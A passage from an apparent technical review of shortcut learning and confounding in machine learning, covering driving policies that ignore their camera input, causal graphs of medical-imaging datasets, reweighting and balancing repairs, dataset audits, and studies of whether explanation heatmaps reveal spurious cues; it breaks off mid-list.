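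Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models to plan a path, using real drives from a collection called nuPlan. The text input gave the car's current motion, its recent path and its navigation goal. Some models also learned to write out their reasoning before planning. These are the scores out of 100 at a horizon of three seconds:

| Trained with | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
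|---|---|---|
| Images, text and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Text only, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, without the text about motion and route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model without images did as well as the full one, even in closed-loop tests. The low scores in the last row are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because images from a single moment don't show how fast the car is going. The closed-loop test was also fairly easy. It lasted three seconds, which left little time for errors to build up, and the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting.

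Song and colleagues then gave one of the reasoning models a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's real speed. The end of its planned path moved by 5.89 m on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the car's recent path, the model planned a turn in the wrong direction in every sample they inspected, while its written reasoning still supported the correct turn. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the plan is based on the scene.

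Other models do depend on their sensors. In *AppleVLM* (2026), the driving score fell from 59.2 to 2.6 when the system had only language input. When He, Lu and colleagues degraded or removed the images given to one driving model in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), its apparent dependence on them differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), adding vision-language features to a planner raised its score by 0.81 points in the ordinary stage of a benchmark and by 2.25 points after the car had been displaced. Most of the 2.25-point gain came from staying on the road.

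A policy can score well even in closed-loop tests without using its camera. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that always chose "slow", whatever the image showed, in a simple highway simulator. It crashed in 3.1% of drives, compared with 37.5% for a scripted controller that knew the exact positions of the other cars. The researchers acknowledge that the scripted controller was weak, but the result shows that the simulator required little perception. One vision-language model chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 drives.

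A more revealing test was to mirror the image, swapping left and right. A policy that uses the image should swap its steering decisions too, but the best of six models did so only 13% of the time. A conventional image-processing program passed the same test perfectly, so the images contained enough information to pass it. Two of the models combined could still detect a dangerously close car with a balanced accuracy of 95%.

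### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The most direct remedy for causal confusion is to collect examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. An older method, DAgger, does this by letting the policy drive, asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, adding those answers to the training data and retraining. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on will soon approach a pedestrian with the light off. The expert's answer there is to brake, which contradicts the shortcut. DAgger can therefore correct the policy without anyone knowing about the light in advance.

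DAgger can need many expert queries. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, it took hundreds on the hill task and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) saves effort by collecting expert answers mainly around the moments when the expert has to take over. *OPTED* (2026) tries to reduce the burden of generating realistic sensor data for every move in the simulator. An alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for how well it drives instead of how closely it imitates the expert. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after adding this kind of closed-loop training to an existing driving system.

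*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) compares several kinds of extra training for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The paper's version of openpilot came third in a 2026 closed-loop driving competition run by NVIDIA. The gain came from training on examples of the car correcting its own sideways errors, while further training to imitate human drives either made no measurable difference or did harm. The corrections mainly improved steering. To keep a safe distance, the system still relied on openpilot's original estimate of the car ahead and a set of hand-written speed rules.

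## What the cases share, shown with causal graphs

A hospital's X-ray equipment, a chest drain and a brake light can all help a model predict the labels in recorded data, but each is associated with the label for a different reason. A test at a new hospital can therefore expose a model's reliance on the equipment but miss its reliance on the chest drain. Causal graphs are a notation for working out which test would expose which shortcut.

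### Nodes, arrows and paths

Each node in a causal graph is a variable, such as the hospital that took an X-ray or whether the patient has pneumonia. An arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, so forcing A to change while keeping everything else the same would change the probabilities of B's values. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, because it rules out any direct effect. The arrows can't form a loop, so a graph of a car whose braking now affects what it sees later needs separate nodes for each moment.

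A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. Whether a path is open depends on the variables in the middle and on which of them the researcher holds fixed, for instance by matching patients or by looking only at cases where the variable has a single value. There are three basic patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Normally | With the middle variable held fixed |
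|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | collapsed lung → drain → tube on the film | Open | Blocked |
| Common cause | beer drinking ← clinic → look of the film | Open | Blocked |
| Common effect | infection → enrolment ← cough | Blocked | Open |

Holding fixed a consequence of a common effect also opens the path. A longer path is open only if it is open at every variable along the way.

The causal graph for the knee X-rays that predicted beer drinking is simple. If beer has no effect on knees, no arrow runs from beer drinking to the X-ray, and every open path between them goes through another variable, such as the clinic or the patient's sex. The graph for a diagnostic model also has the intended path, from the disease through its visible signs to the image. During training, a model can learn to use any open path between the label and the image.

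### How enrolment creates an association

The common-effect pattern is the least intuitive, so it helps to count people. Suppose that 10% of people have an infection and 10% have a cough, and that the two are unrelated. A study enrols everyone who has at least one of them. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 10 enrol | 90 enrol |
| Not infected | 90 enrol | 810 stay out |

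In the whole population, 10% of infected people cough, and so do 10% of uninfected people. Among the 190 who enrol, 10% of the infected cough, but all of the uninfected do, because uninfected people without a cough can't enrol. By the formula used for the pneumonia data, a rule that predicts infection from the *absence* of a cough has an AUC of (1 + 0.9 − 0)/2, or 0.95, among those enrolled, but it would be no better than chance in the whole population.

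A dataset that contains only enrolled people holds enrolment fixed, even if nobody chose to do so. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned that this can affect any study of hospital patients, tested people or volunteers. ("Collider" is the technical name for a common effect.) *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives an example from early in the pandemic. Severely ill people got tested because they were in hospital, and healthcare workers got tested often because of their jobs. Among people with test results, working in healthcare therefore seemed to protect against severe COVID-19.

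In the British voice study, the association was in the opposite direction because most participants from Test and Trace had both symptoms and an infection, while most from REACT-1 had neither. Pigoli and colleagues note that people with symptoms who tested negative through Test and Trace took part much less often than those who tested positive.

Suppose that, from the same 1,000 people, one channel enrols all 10 infected people who cough, and another enrols a random tenth of everyone else: 9 infected people without a cough, 9 uninfected people with one, and 81 people with neither. Now 53% of infected participants cough (10 of 19), compared with 10% of uninfected participants (9 of 90). The graph is the same as before, with arrows from infection and cough into enrolment. It shows that enrolment can create an association, but not whether that association is positive or negative.

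COVID-19 causes coughs, so the graph that Coppock and colleagues drew for the study also has an arrow from infection to symptoms. They point out that enrolment can also create associations between infection and things it doesn't cause, such as age or gender. Age was a plausible example, since the median ages of infected and uninfected participants differed by 12 years, although vaccination and behaviour could also explain some of that difference.

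### Six cases as graphs

In the pneumonia study, the hospital is a confounder in the strict sense, with arrows to both the disease and the X-ray. A third arrow goes directly from the hospital to the label, because the hospitals used different labelling rules.

A collapsed lung leads doctors to insert a chest drain, which then appears on the X-ray, so the drain is the middle of a causal chain. Jabbour and colleagues mention a similar case, in which clinical protocols make patients with pacemakers disproportionately likely to have heart failure. Looking only at patients without drains, or only at patients with them, blocks the path through the drain. But looking only at patients with drains may open another path, because drains have other causes. A patient who has a drain but no collapsed lung must have needed it for another reason, perhaps fluid around the lung, so a network could learn to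 rule out a collapsed lung by spotting the fluid. Patients without drains are therefore the safer test group.

Ink on a mole comes at the end of a longer chain, from cancer to the mole's appearance, to the doctor's suspicion, to the ink. If doctors judged moles only by what the photograph shows, ink would add no information for a model that captured the mole's appearance perfectly, because holding the appearance fixed blocks the path. Real models capture it imperfectly, so ink can still improve their predictions. Doctors may also ask whether a mole has grown, which one photograph can't show, so ink can reflect evidence that the doctor already has but the model can't get any other way.

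The common cause in the radar images is the recording plan, not a natural process. Its planners decided which vehicle would stand where, so the plan determined both the vehicle type and the grass around it.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues draw a causal graph in which the previous state and action are common causes of everything the policy currently observes. Only some of those observations, such as a pedestrian, also cause the expert's next action.

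The table lists the main unwanted path in each case and shows whether three kinds of check would expose a model that uses that path. "Balancing" here means testing on data in which the cue is equally common for every label.

| Case | Unwanted path | External test | Balancing | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | pneumonia ← hospital → film | Yes, at an unfamiliar hospital | Yes, with equal prevalence at each hospital | Yes, if each hospital supplies the same mix of cases |
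| Collapsed lung | collapsed lung → drain → film | Often not, since other hospitals use drains too | Yes, if someone labels the drains | Only with enough untreated patients |
| Skin cancer | cancer → appearance → suspicion → ink → photograph | Only if the new clinic marks moles differently | Yes, if someone labels the ink | Yes, with photographs from before and after marking |
| Voice test | infection → enrolment ← symptoms → recording | Not if recruitment works the same way | Yes, by matching on symptoms | Yes, with a random sample of the public |
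| Radar | vehicle ← recording plan → site → image | Yes, on new ground | Not if each vehicle has its own site | Yes, with every vehicle at every site |
| Driving | braking now ← hazard → earlier braking → brake light | Not with recorded drives from elsewhere | Yes, on the few frames where braking starts or stops | Only if the policy itself drives |

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the new data break the causal path behind it. A recorded drive in another city doesn't break that path, because a human driver still brakes for hazards and the light still comes on when the driver brakes.

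The table simplifies the cases. Coppock and colleagues point out that even a random sample of the public wouldn't remove the path from infection through ordinary symptoms to the voice, so a model could still be detecting only coughs. A low score on an external test also doesn't identify which path is responsible.

### Which way the arrow runs between image and label

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend first working out whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. If the label is a biopsy result, it stands in for the cancer, which causes the mole's appearance. Predicting that label from a photograph means predicting a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. If the label is instead a dermatologist's visual judgement of "benign" or "suspicious", the image causes the label and the prediction is causal.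 To tell the two apart, they ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing could change the dermatologist's judgement but not the biopsy result.

A model trained on visual judgements of moles learns to imitate the people who made them, including their mistakes. Biopsy labels avoid that problem, but doctors order a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy labels leaves out most ordinary moles.

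Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the patient's blood test results. The NIH chest X-ray labels came from such reports, so some may reflect information that isn't in the image.

Castro and colleagues then classify the ways in which new data can differ from the training data. Four of their categories apply to the Indiana films in the pneumonia study:

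| Type of shift | What changes | In the Indiana films | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | 1.0% labelled with pneumonia, against 34.2% at Mount Sinai | Reweight the training data to the new prevalence, if known |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | Outpatients, probably with milder disease | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | How equipment turns the body into an image | Different equipment and markers | Standardise the images or the model's features |
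| Annotation | How people label the same image | A stricter labelling rule | Relabel under one rule |

Prevalence shift alone leaves the AUC unchanged, so a lower AUC at Indiana points to at least one of the other three, or to chance. The AUC can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for very different remedies.

Their fifth category, population shift, covers differences in age, habits or ancestry when the prediction is causal. In principle, a good model can handle these differences if its training data included people like those in the new population.

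### Same data, different remedy

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, apply graphs to medical datasets that cover several groups of patients. A group can be defined by sex or race, but also by the place where patients had their scans. They divide the image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the group. In an unbiased dataset, once the disease features are known, the group features don't help to predict the label:

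P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

This can fail in three ways. The disease can be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), look different in one group (a presentation disparity), or be labelled by different rules in one group (an annotation disparity). Balancing the data can help with a prevalence disparity. A presentation disparity may have no general solution except collecting better data, and an annotation disparity may require relabelling.

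They also give pairs of examples that look the same in recorded data but need opposite treatment. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model that can read age from a brain scan should use it, because the association will hold in other clinics too. In a skin cancer dataset, race may be associated with cancer only because some groups have worse access to a dermatologist, and a developer should remove that association. Jones and colleagues sensibly suggest asking whether the causal path would still exist where the model will be used, but only someone who knows the clinics can answer that.

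Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how much harm annotation disparities do. For each of 11 combinations of a medical dataset and a patient trait, they relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data fell significantly only where a network could identify the group from the image with an AUC above 0.9. Where the group was harder to recognise, the model had to treat both groups alike, so the correct labels in one group mostly made up for the errors in the other. The AUC for identifying a patient's sex ranged from 0.64 in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 in chest X-rays. If the same holds for hospitals, which networks can identify almost perfectly, a careless labelling rule at one hospital could greatly reduce accuracy there.

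Jones and Glocker also report a proof about methods that remove group information that ordinary training would have used. If the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, such a method must also discard information that helps to predict the label. The proof assumes unlimited data, so in practice a repair could still raise an internal test score by luck or by reducing overfitting. But a developer who judges repairs by the internal test will tend to reject the ones that work.

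### Reweighting the data

One common repair is to give each example a weight, so that the label and the suspected cue are no longer associated. With *y* for the label and *z* for the cue, the weight is

w(*y*, *z*) = P(*y*)P(*z*) / P(*y*, *z*)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and cue were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the made-up ruler example, half of 1,000 pictures are malignant, and rulers appear in 60% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones, or 40% overall.

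| Combination | Pictures | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 300 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 200 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 200 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.50 | 300 |
| Benign, ruler | 100 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2.00 | 200 |
| Benign, no ruler | 400 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 300 |

After weighting, 40% of both malignant and benign cases have a ruler, as in the imagined clinic where the model's AUC fell to 0.60. A developer who applied these weights to the internal test would have seen an AUC of 0.60 for the combined rule and 0.70 for appearance alone, and would have chosen appearance alone. When the weights are applied to the training loss, the model can no longer lower that loss by using the ruler.

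Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, derive these weights from a graph in which label and cue are associated but neither causes the other. They prove that, under this graph, the best possible model on the weighted data uses only the features that the label affects, and that its expected loss stays the same however strongly label and cue are associated in new data. The proof requires the data to include every combination of label and cue that would occur if the two were independent. Rieger and colleagues found no malignant mole with a coloured patch beside it in the skin archive, so the formula would divide by zero for that combination, and weighting can't make up for the missing pictures.

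Nearly empty cells are also a problem. Pigoli and colleagues counted 13,199 infected people in the voice study, and only 164 of them came from REACT-1. Making infection independent of the recruitment channel would require giving each of those 164 a weight of about 50, and together they would make up 62% of the weighted infected group. A few odd recordings among them could then change the result. Makar and colleagues reduce this instability by adding a penalty when the model's internal features differ between weighted examples with and without the cue.

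The formula also requires a recorded *z*, and it is easiest to use when *z* has a few clear categories. For continuous cues, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a version that compares the real data with a copy whose labels are shuffled.

How much difference does a second, unbalanced cue make? Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested this with handwritten digits. The network had to say whether a digit was below or above 5, and a band of red or blue noise at the top of the picture was associated with the answer. They balanced the data by choosing which pictures to keep, which has the same aim as weighting. In one version, a green cross on the left or right was also associated with the answer, and they balanced only the noise. In another, the colour of the noise depended partly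 on the digit itself. These are the accuracies:

| Training data | Data like the training data | Without the associations | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not balanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but with a second cue | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but colour also depends on the digit | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when the noise was the only cue and the digit didn't affect it. In the last row, balancing made the label independent of the hidden setting that partly determined the colour, but not of the colour itself, so the network could still use the colour to predict the label. A presentation disparity has the same structure, since the disease and the group both affect the same features.

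Balancing can also do harm when the prediction is causal. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text of a product review whether readers had rated it helpful. They also altered the spelling of common words so that it correlated with the rating. The rating is a common effect of the text and of whatever links the rating to the spelling, so selecting reviews by rating and spelling creates a new association between the spelling and the real content. Balancing made the model less dependent on the spelling, but its accuracy was only about 58%. Training on the unbalanced data with a penalty gave better results. Anyone who uses the formula is therefore assuming a particular causal graph.

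### Why the data can't confirm the graph

At least three different graphs could have produced exactly the same 1,000 ruler pictures:

1. **Cancer leads to the ruler.** Doctors measure the moles that worry them, which include 60% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones.
2. **The clinic affects both.** A specialist clinic uses a ruler in every picture and supplies 300 malignant and 100 benign moles. A family practice never uses one and supplies 200 malignant and 400 benign moles.
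3. **The archive selects pictures.** Rulers and cancer are unrelated in a pool of 2,000 pictures, with 500 of each combination. The archive keeps 60% of the malignant pictures with a ruler and 40% of those without, but 20% of the benign pictures with a ruler and 80% of those without.

All three graphs produce the same counts, so more pictures of the same kind would never show which graph is right. But the graphs differ in when a ruler would help predict cancer. Under the first, a ruler would still triple the odds of cancer within one clinic. Under the second, it would be useless there, because either every picture from that clinic has a ruler or none does. Under the third, it would be useless to anyone who sees patients before pictures are selected for the archive.

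Recording the clinic would distinguish the first graph from the second, so data can rule out some graphs, but they usually can't narrow the list to one. A chain from A through B to C, the same chain reversed, and a common cause B of A and C all imply that A and C are associated until B is held fixed. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent because they imply the same independences. A common effect produces a different pattern, but an unrecorded variable can produce that pattern too. A critic can always add a hidden common cause to a graph that fits the data, and the developer can at best work out how strong it would have to be to matter.

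Experiments provide evidence that recorded data can't, because forcing a variable to take a value cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. When Winkler and colleagues inked harmless moles, the doctor's suspicion no longer determined which moles had ink, so the marking must have caused the extra false alarms. De Haan and colleagues describe a similar test in which switching the brake light on and off by hand doesn't change the driver's braking, which shows that the light isn't a cause of it.

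Much of the remaining evidence comes from knowing how the data was collected. Ink added after a photograph was taken can't have affected the picture, and a scanner bought in 2020 can't have affected films from 2018. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend reconstructing how a dataset was made, including who selected the patients, which machines took the images and what the annotators knew, before drawing the full graph.

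## Auditing a dataset for confounders

A developer who reconstructs how a dataset was made can list possible confounders, such as the scanner or the clinic. An audit checks which of these could mislead a model and ideally finds others that nobody had listed. Auditors can compare the labels with the recorded metadata, try to guess where each example came from, alter the inputs, or examine explanations of a trained model.

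### Comparing labels with metadata

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a model can read it from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties utility and detectability, and its audit, G-AUDIT, measures both for every recorded attribute.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

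utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the made-up ruler example, half of the moles are malignant, so the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether there is a ruler reduces this to 0.88 bits on average, so the ruler's utility is 0.12 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance, which depends on the number of categories.)

Measuring detectability requires some training:

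1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. Train a network on the rest to predict the attribute from the image.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the part set aside, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
4. Compute the mutual information between the predicted and the true attribute.

If one clinic has more cancer cases than others, a network could predict the clinic to some extent just by recognising cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks for malignant and benign images. They skip this precaution when the image causes the label, because the label is then a common effect.

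They ran the audit on the 25,331 skin images of the ISIC 2019 collection, leaving out any with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three don't describe the patient, but they can be proxies for the camera or the clinic. Although the team had resized every image to the same dimensions, the networks could still predict the original height. An audit limited to patient traits would have missed all three.

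A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the team also estimated a worst case. They added an artificial mark that any network could detect, varied how well it predicted the label, and tested the trained models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit on the harm, since the association is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic.

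An attribute that scores high on both measures poses a risk, but a model may still ignore it. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, checked the screening against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased them.

The main weakness is that the audit can only check attributes someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their audit would have found the chest drains automatically, but the NIH dataset had no drain labels, so the audit could not have checked for them. Checking attributes one at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose clinic A uses a flash for every malignant mole and no benign ones, clinic B does the reverse, and each clinic sees equal numbers of both. Neither the clinic nor the flash predicts cancer alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A legitimate sign of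 disease would also score highly on both measures, so an expert has to judge which attributes are a problem.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, asked which attributes a network would use if they matched the label perfectly. They took breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients and trained networks to tell image slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. For each attribute, they chose the training and validation data to create a perfect match, for example by taking all the tumour slices from scanners with one magnetic field strength and all the others from scanners with another. The test patients were a random selection. These are the accuracies of one of their two networks:

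| Attribute tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

Of the more than 100 attributes Won and colleagues examined, field strength and orientation dominated. People can't see the difference between the two field strengths in the images, so a visual check would not have revealed the problem. The orientation cue is less realistic because the team created it by flipping images.

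This screen measures how readily a network learns an attribute, not whether the attribute is confounded in the original collection. In that collection, slices with and without tumours come from the same scans, so field strength should barely predict the label. The screen also needs enough patients on both sides of every split. The team couldn't test nipple retraction because too few patients had it, and many other attributes had too many missing values.

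### Guessing the source

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a test called "Name That Dataset". They mixed images from several datasets and trained a model to identify which dataset each image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, the model would do no better than chance.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the test with larger, more varied datasets and found that modern networks could still distinguish between them. As a control, they split a single dataset at random into several pretend datasets. A network should do no better than chance on new images from these, because there is no real difference to learn. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers have since used the test on driving datasets, number plates, text and 15 public collections of brain scans.

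An auditor can run the same test on hospitals, scanners or recording days. A high score matters only if the label is also more common in some sources than in others. The auditor can calculate how much it matters before anyone trains a diagnostic model. If a network can recognise the source perfectly, the formula from the pneumonia study, (1 + *p* − *q*)/2, gives the AUC it could reach from the source alone.

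The test can't distinguish traces of equipment from real differences between patients. It also depends on how detailed the source labels are. An audit that treated Mount Sinai as one source would have missed the difference between its wards and its emergency department.

### Altering the input or the training

Negative controls, such as hiding the lesion in a skin photograph or predicting beer drinking from a knee X-ray, can show that a model is using unintended information, but they can't identify its source. Adding ink to a mole tests whether one possible source, ink markings on the skin, affects the model's prediction.

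In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary the training and leave the images unchanged. Suppose a model misses more disease in younger patients than in older ones, and the auditor suspects that it uses age as a shortcut. Finding that the model's features encode age wouldn't confirm this, because age can be causally linked to the disease.

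In their test, the auditor trains a network to diagnose the disease and predict age at the same time. Giving the age task more weight makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative weight penalises it for encoding age. The auditor trains a series of models with different weights on the age task and compares the gap between age groups in each. If the gap widens as the encoding of age gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, it has some other cause.

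Brown and colleagues applied the test to radiology and dermatology and found that shortcuts were not responsible for the unfairness in some instances. In those cases, removing the information about age would have been the wrong fix. The test requires the attribute to be recorded, and it can't change the encoding of age in isolation. Worn joints indicate a patient's age and may also be signs of disease, so suppressing information about age can also suppress information about disease.

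### Sorting heatmaps and searching features

A heatmap shows which parts of an image contributed to a model's output. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the units of the previous layer and repeats this backwards through the network until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used such heatmaps to find that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of some photographs. An auditor who looked at only a few heatmaps could easily miss this, because many horse pictures have no tag. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes heatmaps for a large set of images, measures the similarity between each pair of heatmaps and groups them into clusters. Ideally, each cluster represents one way the classifier reaches its answer, so a person only needs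 to inspect a few images from each.

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on small datasets of about 1,000 images, where a misleading cue matched the label in up to 98% of cases. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was a watermark that could be faint or bold, SpRAy marked 30 photographs of unsmiling faces as having the bold version, but only six had it. When the cue for blond hair was the person's gender, the researchers found no usable clusters.

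On tissue slides from two hospitals, SpRAy's clusters picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images, rather than the colour difference between the hospitals that the researchers were looking for. The bar appeared in only one class, so it was a real spurious correlation, and finding it was arguably a success for an audit. But automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to outline clusters by hand after trying many settings. They question whether someone who didn't already know the cue could have done this.

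In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. For each class, they weighted the features just before the network's output by their effect on the class's score, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the training images varied in these weighted features. They generated an artificial image for each of the top 128 components and kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each of these ten, a person looked at the artificial image, the five training photographs that activated the component most, and the photographs' heatmaps.

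This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes. One was the bird feeder, which is clearly visible in 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds. To confirm such findings, the team collected real photographs of the feature without the object. Real photographs avoid the unnatural edges that editing can leave. Four different networks classified pictures of feeders with no hummingbird as hummingbirds.

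Thirteen hours is a short time for an audit of this size. But the texture that a scanner leaves in an X-ray is much harder to recognise as irrelevant than a feeder, which is obviously not a bird.

### When nobody suspects the cue

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) provides the most serious evidence against using explanations to find unknown cues. The researchers built models with a known shortcut and checked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who wasn't expecting it.

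One study used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. In each training set, the researchers added a cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of cue and class.

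They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, produced by four methods. The second was concept scores, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to a concept the user names, such as the wrist or the tag. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on a particular decision.

For hand X-rays that contained the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. The normal model's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. A highlighted ruler or marker is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even in images that contained it.

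An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the spurious and normal models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no one would have detected the problem from the heatmaps. But on their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ for three methods. An auditor, however, has no normal model to compare with, and two normal models might differ just as much.

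Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but scores for other concepts did not indicate a problem. Ranking the training images helped only if the user started from an image that contained the cue.

The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that there might be spurious cues and others didn't. These are the median ratings:

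| Explanation shown | Normal model, unwarned / warned | Spurious model, unwarned / warned |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Only the warned participants with concept scores rejected the spurious model. "Ineffective" is slightly too strong a word for the other conditions, because unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But they still gave it a neutral 3, which wouldn't stop anyone from releasing it. The participants judged dog breeds. Radiologists might be better at noticing something odd in an X-ray, though probably not a blur or a scanner's noise pattern.

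*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods. It too compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, so it provides stronger evidence that the explanations contain a usable signal than that an auditor with only one model could find it. Explanations are better suited to checking for a suspected confounder than to discovering an unknown one.

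### Collecting, balancing and correcting

The most reliable response to a confounder is to collect data in which it no longer predicts the label. Developers can do this by adding to the existing dataset. If a skin archive has no melanomas with a coloured patch beside them, the developer needs pictures of that combination, preferably from the clinics that supplied the rest, because pictures from a new clinic would have their own distinguishing features. Discarding data can also help. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays in which careful data selection improved results on outside data, despite leaving a smaller dataset.

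A developer who can't collect new data can rebalance the existing data or correct the model. Müller and Berens compared the two approaches. In one experiment, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training X-rays. In another, they had to detect deposits in retinal scans, and the spurious cue was an artificial image filter. Rebalancing showed the network the rare combinations of diagnosis and cue more often. The main alternative split the network's features into one set for the disease and one for the cue, and penalised statistical dependence between the two sets, measured by distance correlation. In the "reversed" tests below, 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training.

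| Training | Chest X-rays: balanced / reversed AUC | Retinal scans: balanced / reversed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Features separated | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

On the chest X-rays, simple rebalancing produced most of the improvement, and separating the features added little. The need for correction also depended on the strength of the correlation. On the retinal scans, the corrections brought clear gains only once the correlation reached 90% or more, while several of them already helped on the chest X-rays at 70–85%.

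Those experiments drew on collections of tens of thousands of images, so even a rare combination could supply a useful number of examples. Delzer and Bender made the problem much harder. In most of their datasets, there were 800 training images, only eight of which had any given rare combination, and the validation set had two. They compared several corrections:

- **Last-layer retraining** adjusts only the network's final layer, on a small balanced set.
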